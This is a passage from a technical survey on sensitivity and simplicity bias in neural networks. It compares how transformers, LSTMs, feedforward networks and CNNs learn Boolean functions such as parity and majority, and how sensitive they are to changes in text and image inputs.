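|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| AND of two chosen bits | 1 | 0.5 | 780 |
| XOR of two chosen bits | 2 | 0 | 780 |
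| Parity of four chosen bits | 4 | 0 | 91,390 |
| Majority | 5.01 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Parity of all bits | 40 | 0 | 1 |

Majority is more sensitive than the parity of four bits, yet gradient training finds it far more easily because each bit alone is correlated with the output. A ranking by sensitivity alone would therefore wrongly predict that majority is harder to learn. No single bit is correlated with the four-bit parity, so the learner has to search for the right set of bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues reported that transformers sometimes do well on sparse parities, which is consistent with this explanation because 91,390 candidate sets are few enough to search in a long training run.

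Low sensitivity still limits how hard the search can be. Average sensitivity is a weighted mean of set sizes in the Fourier expansion, so a function with average sensitivity s has at least half its weight on sets of at most 2s bits. A learner can find much of the function by checking every set up to that size, and for small s the number of such sets is a modest power of n. A balanced function of high sensitivity may have all its weight on large sets, in which case small sets give no signal.

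The correlation argument also doesn't explain differences between architectures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and feedforward networks on parities of half the input bits. The transformers handled noisy labels better but had trouble learning larger parities even with plenty of data, while the feedforward networks improved steadily as the data grew. The statistical-query bound is the same for both, so the gap must have another cause. The transformers' stronger preference for low-sensitivity functions is a plausible one, but they also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and stronger regularisation, any of which could have contributed.

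## Training experiments on known Boolean functions

Researchers train several kinds of network on the same examples to find out why one architecture learns a function that another fails to learn. Because they chose the target function, they can also check whether a network that fits the examples has learned the target or a different function that matches it on those examples.

### Labels with no pattern

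Training a network on labels that follow no rule is one way to reveal its biases. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, labeled each by coin toss, and trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size until they made no errors on those strings. They repeated this for 20 sets of strings, with 100 runs of each architecture, and estimated each network's sensitivity after every pass through the data.

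The examples put almost no constraint on sensitivity. Only a pair of strings that differ in a single bit would give direct evidence about it. The chance that 1,000 random 40-bit strings include such a pair is about 1 in 55,000. A function that outputs 1 on the 500 or so examples labeled 1, and 0 on every other string, fits the data with an average sensitivity below 10⁻⁷. Choosing the outputs for all strings outside the examples by coin toss fits the data equally well but gives an average sensitivity of about 20. Where a trained network falls between these extremes therefore depends on its architecture and training.

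Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures. Once the networks had fitted all the labels, the transformers computed consistently less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. With the Xavier initialization used for all the networks, untrained transformers are only somewhat less sensitive than untrained LSTMs, so much of the gap must have opened during training. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find the same gap when they trained the two architectures to classify film reviews.

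### Full parity and sparse parity

Random labels follow no rule that a network could apply to new inputs. To test whether a preference for low sensitivity helps a network generalise, Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore trained both architectures on functions they had chosen. For the two 40-bit parity tasks, they trained the networks on 30,000 strings and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
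|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Fail even on the training strings | Generalise well |
| Parity of four chosen bits out of 40 | Generalise well | Fit every training string, near 50% on new ones |
| The same with 5–20% wrong labels | Perfect on new strings | Fit the wrong labels too, near 50% on new strings |
| Majority of five chosen bits out of 50–200, with wrong labels | Near-perfect on new strings | Below 75% on new strings at the longer lengths |

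Bhattamishra and colleagues also reproduced the reversal between the first two rows within a single training set. They labelled 15,000 strings of 30 bits by full parity if the first bit was 1 and by the parity of four chosen bits if it was 0. The LSTMs fitted all the training strings, but on new strings they were right on nearly all the full parities and only half the sparse ones. The transformers did the opposite, and their training accuracy stopped at about 75%, as one would expect if they fitted the sparse parities and did no better than chance on the full ones. Every network trained on both functions, so differences in the settings for the two tasks can't explain the reversal.

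Transformers and LSTMs responded differently to wrong training labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, a transformer's training accuracy levelled off at about 90% while its accuracy on new strings reached 100%, because it had learned the rule without fitting the wrong labels. In some runs, it began to memorise them after much longer training. LSTMs memorised them from the start and ended up with functions much more sensitive than the target, whereas the transformers' functions matched the target's sensitivity.

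Transformers can also memorise. With 2,500 examples, they learned the four-bit parity in fewer than 10,000 steps, but with 1,000 examples they memorised the training strings in every run. Yet 1,000 examples are far more than a learner would need to identify the right parity if it considered only the 91,390 possible four-bit parities. About 17 would be enough if they were well chosen.

On 50-bit strings, transformers learned every function they were given that depended on three bits, even with 10% of the labels wrong. But Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good generalisation with five relevant bits out of 100, and Kövér and colleagues saw similar failures on parities of five or more bits out of 100. The normalised average sensitivity of a five-bit parity at 100 bits is 0.05, slightly lower than the 0.06 of a three-bit parity at 50 bits, so judging by sensitivity, the failed task should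 be easier. The number of possible sets of relevant bits explains the failure much better, since it rises from 19,600 to 75 million.

AND has no such search problem, because each relevant bit is correlated with the answer. Edelman and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the AND of three hidden bits in strings of 100 to 800 bits, using 50 to 200 examples. They ran 50 trials for each combination and counted a trial as a success if accuracy on new strings exceeded 99% at some point. The threshold has to be high because a model that always answers 0 is right 87.5% of the time.

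In every trial the network fitted its training examples perfectly, but with too few examples it did so without finding the three bits. With 400-bit strings, for instance, one run with 100 examples memorised them and one with 200 found the rule. The number of examples needed for success in half the trials grew more slowly than the length of the strings. This fits the paper's theory, in which that number grows with the logarithm of the length. In principle, identifying the three bits takes about 32 examples for 100-bit strings and about 48 for 800-bit strings, since each answer carries about half a bit of information.

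Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on the parity of three hidden bits in strings of 10, 15 and 20 bits, with 2,048 new strings at every step. The error stayed at the level of guessing and then fell abruptly. They called this success a mystery, because theory suggested that a learner had to search through the possible sets of three bits. Barak and colleagues later described a faint signal in the first gradient, which is a plausible explanation.

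### Why transformers do better on sparse functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that a preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parities. The four-bit parity has average sensitivity 4, but a function that is constant except on isolated training strings can also fit thousands of examples of the parity, and its average sensitivity is close to 0. A learner that simply chose the least sensitive function that fit the data would therefore not learn the parity.

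A transformer's architecture suits sparse functions because attention can select the few relevant positions. In Edelman and colleagues' construction, the feedforward network computes a function of the bits at those positions, and the network doesn't need to store the other bits. If four relevant positions have attention scores 8 points higher than the other 36, they together receive 99.7% of the attention. For strings a hundred times as long, still with four relevant positions, the gap has to grow by less than 5 points to give the same share.

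An LSTM can process every bit the same way when computing full parity, but for a sparse parity it must track its position in the input so that it can ignore most of the bits. A finite-state machine needs two states for full parity and dozens for the parity of four chosen bits out of 40. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons may have favored LSTMs by using tasks like full parity, which suit a machine that reads its input in sequence.

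However, keeping track of position can't be the whole difficulty, because LSTMs still memorised the sparse parities when they received a learned code for each bit's position along with the bit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a penalty on large weights didn't help either. They slowed the memorisation and, when strong enough, prevented the LSTM from fitting the training strings at all. Bhattamishra and colleagues say they don't know why LSTMs overfit here.

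When the positions of the relevant bits varied, however, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well. In another set of tasks, the strings contained a third symbol, 2, at random places, and the answer was the parity or majority of five chosen bits after removing all the 2s. For example, 2102202221 stands for 1001. The difference between the models disappeared even though, informally, these functions are no more sensitive than before, since the 2s don't affect the answer. Both models generalised on inputs of up to about 40 symbols for parity and 100 for majority, and both failed on longer ones. Transformers did better only when the lengths varied very little.

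This result counts against an explanation based on sensitivity alone, and Bhattamishra and colleagues list it as evidence against their hypothesis. It is expected if transformers succeed by attending to fixed positions, because the relevant bits no longer have fixed positions. To find the seventh bit, the network must count the extra symbols before it.

### Transformers and feedforward networks

A feedforward network has a separate weight for every input position, so it doesn't need to keep track of position. Paren compared such networks with transformers on parities of half the input bits, and also varied the amount of data. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both types of network learned these parities reliably on strings of up to 16 bits. At 16 bits, the training examples covered only about an eighth of the 65,536 rows in the truth table, and the networks filled in the rest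 correctly.

With ten times as many examples, the feedforward networks learned parities on strings of up to 22 bits. The transformers got worse. For 18-bit strings, their accuracy was:

| Training examples | On training strings, 10,000 steps | On new strings, 10,000 steps | On training strings, steps scaled with data | On new strings, steps scaled with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
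| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised a training set of 2,400 examples but couldn't fit one of 80,000. In the last two columns, each network trained for 1.25 steps per example, so it saw every string about 320 times whatever the size of the set. On this schedule, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy. Both settings give 10,000 steps for 8,000 examples, so the difference of about five points in that row is probably variation between runs.

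The transformer could therefore learn the parity, but with 80,000 examples the more varied data slowed it down so much that it ran out of steps. When every batch consisted of new strings, it did not learn parities of 12 bits or more within 10,000 steps. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps, and on all of it afterwards, worked better than using all the data throughout. Paren suggests, but has not tested, that the useful signal in the gradient weakens relative to the noise as the data become more varied.

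Paren created noise by flipping one relevant bit in some examples, which has the same effect as mislabelling them. The feedforward networks tended to memorise these errors, as the LSTMs did in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments. More data widened the transformers' advantage.

The transformers' larger size is unlikely to explain their difficulty with long parities. The smallest feedforward network, with about 2,000 parameters, reliably learned parities on strings of up to 18 bits when trained on new strings throughout, while the smallest transformer, with about 40,000, struggled with eight bits. The trends also held when Paren gave the transformer the feedforward network's learning rate. The networks still differed in regularisation, so the experiment compares two common combinations of architecture and training settings more than the architectures alone.

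In a further test, each input contained six separate parities. Five short ones each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and a longer one always agreed with it. A majority vote of the short parities is right about 68% of the time, so a network could make early progress without the reliable parity. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training set almost perfectly but usually failed to use the reliable parity when it had ten bits or more. With unlimited new data, which can't be memorised, the feedforward networks improved but the transformers often got worse. A preference for easily learned features can therefore stop a transformer from finding a rule that explains every example.

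### Leaving out part of the input space

In these experiments, the new strings came from the same distribution as the training strings. Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied training sets that leave out a whole region, such as all strings in which two particular bits are both 1. The training error doesn't depend on the values a function takes in that region.

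"Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum" reports that when part of the input space is left out of training, several kinds of network, including some transformers, fill it in with the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. More exactly, this function has the least possible Fourier weight on the largest sets of bits, then the least on the next largest, and so on down. The paper proves this for some simple models, but the evidence for transformers is experimental.

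Take XOR of two bits, with −1 for "true", and leave out the case in which both are true. XOR is the product $x_1x_2$. On the three remaining cases, it has the same values as a function of degree 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR: x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (left out) | +1 | −3 |

Every function of these two bits that fits the first three rows has the form

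$$x_1x_2+a(1-x_1)(1-x_2),$$

because the second term is zero whenever either bit is +1. The coefficient on the pair is 1 + a, so the lowest-degree fit has a = −1, which gives $x_1+x_2-1$. In the missing case its value is −3, and the sign of that number means "true". A network with this preference has seen three of the four rows of XOR and completed them as OR. It makes no training errors and is wrong on every string in the region that was left out.

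OR also has lower average sensitivity than XOR (1 against 2), so a preference for low sensitivity would predict the same mistake. The rule about degree is more precise because it specifies the real-valued function that the network computes. But Abbe and colleagues found exceptions to this rule, with larger learning rates and in some other kinds of network, in which solutions kept some weight on larger sets.

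The rule predicts that a network trained on short strings can fail on longer ones. Suppose a network is trained to compute parity on 40-bit inputs whose last 20 bits are always 0. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, parity is the product of the bits, so the last 20 don't change it and the lowest-degree fit is the parity of the first 20. On strings that use all 40 bits, the network would ignore the last 20 and be right only half the time.

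### Errors in the input bits

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a preference for simple functions does harm. They computed each answer from a clean bit string, then flipped each bit with probability p and trained the network on the noisy string with the original answer. They wanted to know whether the network would give the right answers on clean strings.

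The best possible prediction from a damaged string is the answer that was more likely for the clean string behind it. In the Fourier expansion, the damage multiplies the coefficient on each set S by $(1-2p)^{|S|}$. The best predictor is the sign of the resulting sum:

$$f^*(z)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_S(1-2p)^{|S|}\,\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(z)\Big)$$

Coefficients on large sets shrink the most, so f* is usually less sensitive than the true function f. For two-bit AND and p = 0.3, the expansion becomes

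$$0.5+0.2x_1+0.2x_2-0.08x_1x_2,$$

which is positive for all four inputs, although only 0.02 when both are true. The best predictor therefore always answers "false". A learner that minimises its error on the damaged strings won't learn AND, however much data it has.

A parity has only one term in its expansion, and shrinking that term doesn't change its sign, so f* = f. For a four-bit parity and p = 0.1, the damaged string still has the right parity about 70% of the time, so the damage is equivalent to wrong labels on about 30% of the examples. Majority over an odd number of bits also has f* = f. Parity and majority are therefore unusually favourable to a learner with damaged inputs.

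Transformers did well on functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each level of input damage on the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40 and of three bits out of 50. Even with modest damage, the best LSTM was worse than the median transformer, which came close to the best possible accuracy. Hardly any LSTMs learned the parity of four bits out of 20 from damaged inputs. Some transformers did, although many failed.

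The results were different for 3,200 random functions of five to seven bits, hidden in strings of ten. For random truth tables on many bits, Peters and colleagues show that the normalised average sensitivity of f* is about

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

This gives 0.5 without damage, 0.43 at p = 0.1 and 0.24 at p = 0.3. In the experiment, transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on damaged strings but often gave wrong answers on clean ones. They did worse the further the sensitivity of f* fell below that of f.

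That correlation is weak evidence about the transformers' bias. When f* is more accurate than f on the damaged data, any learner that trains successfully will learn f*, whatever its bias. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they constructed a function for which f and f* are almost equally accurate.

The function f looks at eight of 14 bits and gives 1 when exactly three or four of them are ones. At p = 0.2, calculating the probabilities shows that f* also gives 1 when two are ones. The two functions disagree on 11% of clean strings, and their average sensitivities are 3.5 for f and 2.6 for f*. On damaged strings, f is right 62.0% of the time and f* 62.4%. With 10,000 training examples, this difference is about the size of ordinary sampling error, so the data hardly favour either function.

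The transformers converged toward f*, while the LSTMs memorised the training set and so learned neither function. Peters and colleagues then rewarded sensitivity by adding the term $-\lambda\,s(\hat f)$ to the training loss, where $\hat f$ is the network's function. (The abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula and the argument require a reward.) With λ = 1, most of the transformers came much closer to the true function. Because the change targeted only sensitivity, this is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had held them back.

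The remedy worked only for a narrow range of λ, and it can't help when the data clearly favour f*. Peters and colleagues also tested the majority of four bits out of 30, counting a tie as 1. At p = 0.32, f* is the OR of the four bits, which differs from the majority on a quarter of clean strings. No transformer came close to learning the majority, with or without the reward.

Peters and colleagues conclude that transformers are particularly ineffective at learning from damaged inputs. Their results support a narrower claim, because LSTMs did no better on the constructed function and much worse on parity and odd majority. For their random functions, f* also usually equalled f when fewer than about 10% of the bits were flipped. The bias hurt learning when errors were frequent and two functions fit the data almost equally well.

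### Dependence on length, tuning and input distribution

The contrast between transformers and LSTMs appears only within a certain range of input lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that both architectures learned full and sparse parity on strings of up to 20 bits. By 40 bits, transformers failed on full parity and LSTMs failed on sparse parity, and at 100 bits transformers also failed on sparse parity over five bits. An experiment at a single length can therefore make either architecture look better, or show no difference.

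Failure is also harder to establish than success, since another setting might have worked. Bhattamishra and colleagues searched widely, using about 400 GPU-hours on LSTMs for the four-bit parity alone. But neither architecture learned full or sparse parity with plain stochastic gradient descent, and all their successes depended on the Adam optimiser. Without Adam, they would have concluded that LSTMs can't learn full parity. Peters and colleagues chose settings that worked on clean data in at least 70% of runs for most tasks, so their failures on damaged data are less likely to have come from a network that was too small.

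The networks are tiny by current standards. In Peters and colleagues' parity experiment, the median transformer had about 33,000 parameters and the median LSTM about 47,000. Larger networks would not necessarily do better. When Paren doubled the transformer's width and the number of training steps and used 30 times as many examples, the results got worse, although the number of steps had grown far less than the data.

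Almost all these experiments draw each bit independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely, which makes parity much harder to learn. If each bit is instead 0 three quarters of the time, each relevant bit of a four-bit parity has a correlation of about 0.11 with the answer, while the irrelevant bits still have none. That is close to the 0.125 correlation that makes 40-bit majority easy. The function is the same, but a learner can now find the relevant bits one at a time. A transformer's failure on parity with uniform inputs is therefore weak evidence that it would fail to learn the same parity when 0s and 1s are not equally common.

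## Sensitivity measured in language and vision models

To measure sensitivity in models trained on text or images, researchers first have to choose which changes to the input count, and their choice affects the result. A bit can only be flipped, but a word has tens of thousands of possible replacements, and an image patch can change in countless ways, most of which never occur in a real photograph.

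### Changing one word or one patch

Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and images as a grid of patches. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced each word of a sentence, one at a time, with each of ten words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The fraction of replacements that changed the predicted label, averaged over all words and sentences, corresponds to normalised average sensitivity, with words in place of bits. But a random word usually turns the sentence into nonsense, and we may learn little about the task from a model's answers to nonsense.

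Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, used replacements that fit the context. Let f give each text a score from −1 to +1, such as −1 for a negative film review and +1 for a positive one, and let P be a set of positions in the text x. The sensitivity of f to P is the variance of the score when the words in P vary as they would in real text and all other words stay fixed:

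$$s(f,x,P)=\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X)\,\big|\,X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\big)$$

A language model proposed ten replacements for "seductive" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and all ten left the review positive, so the estimated sensitivity to that word is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", only some replacements for "funny" made the review negative, which gave a variance of 0.58. The maximum variance is 1, which occurs when the labels −1 and +1 are equally likely.

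No single adjective decides the first review, but replacing all three could reverse it. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks, add up the sensitivities to the blocks, and take the division that gives the largest total:

$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}s(f,x,P_i)$$

This block sensitivity roughly counts the separate places where a plausible change could reverse the answer.

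Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, needed a measure that works for both images and text. They add random noise to one patch, or to the vector that represents one token, and check whether the predicted class changes. For an input with T tokens or patches, the sensitivity is

$$S=\frac1T\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\Pr[\text{noise on token }\tau\text{ changes the prediction}],$$

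averaged over the dataset. They chose noise over random replacement because its strength sets how far the altered input lies from the original. For text, however, they used strong noise. They first normalised each token's vector, which gives its entries a variance of about 1, then added noise with a variance of 15. That practically erases the token. Noise with a variance of 4 led to similar conclusions.

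### Which language tasks are sensitive

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks. They generated replacement words with XLNet, a language model that can fill in words anywhere in a text. No dataset contains the right answers for the altered texts, so they took the answers from strong models, usually RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that they trained further on each task. They couldn't try every set of words, so their estimates are lower bounds. When they did try every set for 20 short sentences, the average estimate rose only from 1.35 to 1.59, and the sentences ranked in almost the same order.

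Simple text classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, mostly had block sensitivities below three. The highest averages came from three tasks that require some reasoning: deciding whether one text implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). In one RTE example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that he worked there. The models found five separate places where a change could break the implication, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the conclusion. That is still few for a text of more than twenty words, since a parity function over the same words would be sensitive to every one.

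Simple models also did worse on tasks with higher sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues measured how much each model reduced errors relative to always giving the most common answer. Across tasks, this reduction correlated with sensitivity at −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining. The averaging classifier's result is expected, since Hahn and colleagues proved that classifiers which average features of k neighbouring words have a block sensitivity of at most a constant times k², however long the text. An LSTM has no such limit, so its difficulty with high-sensitivity tasks must come from learning.

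For RoBERTa, the correlation was only −0.05. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining turns a text into representations from which a low-sensitivity function can compute the answer, much as such a function can compute parity from running parities. A model can therefore solve a sensitive task even if its final layers compute only low-sensitivity functions.

To check whether the high estimates for reasoning tasks came from RoBERTa changing its answer when it shouldn't, the researchers asked people to label the altered texts. Sensitivities based on these labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for sentiment and 0.91 for RTE. For RTE, they were somewhat lower than RoBERTa's but still clearly higher than for sentiment. A weak model, by contrast, gives estimates that are too low. An LSTM that did no better than chance on RTE had a sensitivity of about 0.5 on every input, so a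 trained model's sensitivity reflects the task only if the model has learned it.

### Separating the data from the architecture

Any network that learns a low-sensitivity task will have low sensitivity on typical inputs, whatever the bias of its architecture. Low sensitivity in a trained transformer is therefore not evidence that transformers are biased toward low-sensitivity functions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues showed the influence of the data using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews. They replaced about 65,000 labels with random binary labels, which raises the normalised sensitivity of the labelling to about one half. Transformers and LSTMs both fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but took far longer than the few passes they needed for the true ones. Both architectures can therefore learn high-sensitivity functions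 on this data, so the true labels must account for much of the low sensitivity seen in ordinary training.

Isolating the effect of architecture on sensitivity requires training different networks on the same data to the same training accuracy, then altering their inputs in the same way. The task then requires the same sensitivity from every network. At high training accuracy, the networks also give nearly the same answers on the training examples, so they can differ mainly on the altered inputs, where the training data don't determine the answer. This comparison can't detect a bias that all the architectures share, and it can show that architecture causes a difference only if the training methods are similar.

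Whether a bias toward low sensitivity helps also depends on the sensitivity of the data. Hahn and Rofin expect transformers to generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity, and they note that the bias may not always be useful. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a graph-search task in which changing the one token that names the target changes the whole answer. By the definition used here, such a task is highly sensitive only if many other tokens can also change the answer. FIRST also has one decisive token, yet its sensitivity is low.

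### Transformers compared with other networks

Vasudeva and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of architecture. On images, they compared vision transformers with feedforward networks and convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks to similar training accuracies with the same optimiser. They measured sensitivity on training images because differences on new images could also come from differences in how well the networks generalise. On text, they trained small RoBERTa-style transformers and LSTMs from scratch to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) or whether two questions are duplicates (QQP).

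| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.015 | ResNet-18 0.052 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.010 | CNN 0.045, feedforward networks 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet (large photo collection), pretrained models | 0.019 | ConvNext 0.034 |
| MRPC | 0.001 and 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
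| QQP | 0.02 and 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformers were less sensitive in every row, but the gap varied widely. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, the less sensitive of the two CNNs, was about 17 times as sensitive as the more sensitive transformer. For the large pretrained models on ImageNet, the ratio was less than two. The two CNNs on CIFAR-10 also differed from each other by a factor of more than four, so knowing that a network is a CNN isn't enough to predict its sensitivity.

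ConvMixer cuts the image into patches as a vision transformer does, but processes them with convolutions instead of attention. Its sensitivity matched ResNet-18's, so dividing the image into patches doesn't explain the transformers' low sensitivity. Changing the transformer's depth or number of attention heads made little difference, and training it with Adam raised its sensitivity only slightly.

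The gap also depends on the kind of noise. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole image, the ratio of ResNet-18's sensitivity to the transformer's on CIFAR-10 fell from about 17 to about 2. They therefore prefer noise on single patches, which separates the architectures better. But a measure chosen for that reason isn't neutral evidence of how much the architectures differ. The safer conclusion is that transformers were less sensitive under both kinds of noise, and that the difference was much larger when most of the image remained clean. A plausible reason is that attention can draw on the clean patches when only one is damaged.

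There is reason to doubt the MRPC result, despite its 75-fold gap. In a 50-token sentence pair, a sensitivity of 0.002 means that on average only 0.1 tokens would change the answer if noise erased them, so in about nine pairs out of ten no single token mattered. Yet Hahn and colleagues found MRPC to be one of the most sensitive of their 15 tasks. Their measure differs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model that judged paraphrases well should react when a key word disappears. The small transformer may have given almost the same answer to most pairs, or fitted the training pairs in a way that has little to do with paraphrase. Vasudeva and colleagues describe matching the number of layers and training from scratch in the text experiments, but neither step rules out these explanations. The threefold gap on QQP is more believable, since Hahn and colleagues found low sensitivity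 on that task.

Vasudeva and colleagues also tested whether a transformer is biased toward low sensitivity or only toward using few tokens. They trained a single attention layer on artificial sequences that either of two rules could classify. One rule used a rare but fully reliable token, and the other took a majority vote among many common tokens. When the reliable token appeared three times and the vote was close, the first rule had the lower sensitivity (0 against 0.29), and the network learned it. When the reliable token appeared once and the vote was lopsided, the second rule had the lower sensitivity (0 against 0.03), and the network learned that instead. A bias toward using few tokens would not explain the second result. However, repeating a token or widening a majority may also strengthen the training signal for the corresponding rule, which could explain both results without any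 bias toward low sensitivity.

### The sentiment data show no gap

Bhattamishra and colleagues made a similar comparison on sentiment, but their transformers did not end up less sensitive than their LSTMs. They trained one- and two-layer models of both kinds on SST and IMDB film reviews. They measured how often replacing a word changed the label and how far it moved the predicted probabilities. They also measured sensitivity to noise added to word vectors, much as Vasudeva and colleagues did later. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures. Bhattamishra and colleagues list the lack of a gap as a negative result for their hypothesis, alongside the tasks with variable-length strings.

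The noise-based measures could disagree because each network learns its own word vectors, and the same noise disturbs long vectors less than short ones. Vasudeva and colleagues normalised the vectors to control for this, but replacing words avoids the problem altogether, and it showed no gap on sentiment either. The task may also be a reason, since reviewers usually repeat their verdict in several words, so both architectures may have learned equally redundant functions. Comparing the architectures by word replacement on a more sensitive task, with equal training accuracies, would help to decide between these explanations.

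Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested a pretrained RoBERTa, which had lower sensitivity and higher test accuracy than the models trained from scratch, including other transformers. Because those transformers also use attention, RoBERTa's lower sensitivity must come from its pretraining or larger size. Across all these models, those more sensitive to word replacement had a larger drop in accuracy from training to test data.

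### Robustness and flat minima

A network whose answer seldom changes when a single patch is damaged should also cope better with corrupted images. Vasudeva and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which alters the test images with 14 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. The vision transformers were more accurate than the CNNs on almost all of them. Since these networks differ in many other ways, Vasudeva and colleagues also lowered a transformer's sensitivity directly, in one case by adding noisy copies of the training images and in another by penalising any change in output when noise was added to one random patch. Both methods made the transformer more robust, especially to noise and blur. This is better evidence that low sensitivity improves robustness than the comparison between architectures, although training on noise should help against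 noise anyway.

Lower sensitivity may also be linked to flat solutions, or flat minima. In a linear model with weights θ, changing the input x by Δx has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta x}{\|x\|^2}\,x,$$

because both add θ·Δx. For larger networks this is only an analogy, so Vasudeva and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. Small random changes to the weights moved the outputs of an ordinary vision transformer by 39.2 on average and those of a transformer trained with the sensitivity penalty by 9.0. Much of that drop could come from smaller outputs, since the penalty acts on differences between outputs. The share of predictions that changed is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 53% to 40%. The direction agrees with Hahn and Rofin's sharpness theorem for bit strings, but one pair of training settings can't establish a general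 rule.

Sensitivity can also reveal changes during training that don't show up in accuracy. In a one-layer transformer learning to add numbers modulo 113, sensitivity fell steadily from about epoch 3,000, while accuracy on new sums stayed low until about epoch 9,800.

### Noise on every input at once

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, raise two objections to average sensitivity. Its theory concerns bits and doesn't carry over easily to functions of real numbers, and it misses how unevenly language models weight the positions in a text. They propose to disturb all inputs together. Let X be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and let Z be another such vector. For a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the noise stability of f is

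$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)],\qquad Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z.$$

For functions of bits, each bit of Y equals the corresponding bit of X with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and the Fourier expansion gives

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2.$$

At ρ = 0.9, FIRST has stability 0.90, three-bit majority 0.86, and the parity of 40 bits only 0.015. For real inputs, the formula has the same form, with a family of polynomials in place of the parities. Noise stability also gives the average sensitivity s(f), which is the slope of Stab_ρ(f) at ρ = 1 and equals the sum of $|S|\hat f(S)^2$.

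High stability limits how much weight f can have on large sets. Suppose the squared coefficients add up to 1, the stability is 1 − δ, and a share W of the weight lies on sets of at least T inputs. Each unit of that weight lowers the stability by at least $1-\rho^T$, so W is at most $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$. Average sensitivity gives the upper bound s(f)/T. Haris and colleagues computed both bounds for texts of 256 tokens and sets of at least 15, and noise stability gave the tighter one for both models they compared. For RoBERTa, the bound was 0.02 with noise stability and 0.19 with average sensitivity. For BERT, an older transformer, the bounds were 0.02 and 0.04.

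Haris and colleagues measured the influence of the token at each position by the average size of the output's gradient with respect to that token. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, every token had some influence, but only five to ten of the 256 each had at least a tenth of the total, so together these few had at least half. The first and last tokens consistently had the most. Haris and colleagues make a weak comparison between this count and the up to 1,024 such tokens that a theorem of Friedgut would allow at low average sensitivity, since at most ten tokens can each hold a tenth of any total.

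Average sensitivity doesn't show this concentration because it adds up the influences of all positions, and noise stability doesn't show it either. For example, FIRST depends on a single bit, while the sum of n bits divided by √n depends equally on all of them, yet both have stability ρ and average sensitivity 1. To see which positions matter, we have to look at each position's influence separately. When Vasudeva and colleagues did this for their small models, the LSTMs were most sensitive to the last tokens, while the transformers' sensitivity was fairly even across tokens, except for a special token at the start.

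Haris and colleagues also rewarded noise stability during training. This cut the time a transformer needed to learn addition modulo 113 from about 4,500 steps to 3,300. On WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, a transformer trained to predict the next token reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. Greater stability can therefore speed up training, at least on these tasks. These experiments don't show that transformers are naturally more stable than other networks, because all the trained language models were transformers.

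## What the bias predicts about logic circuits

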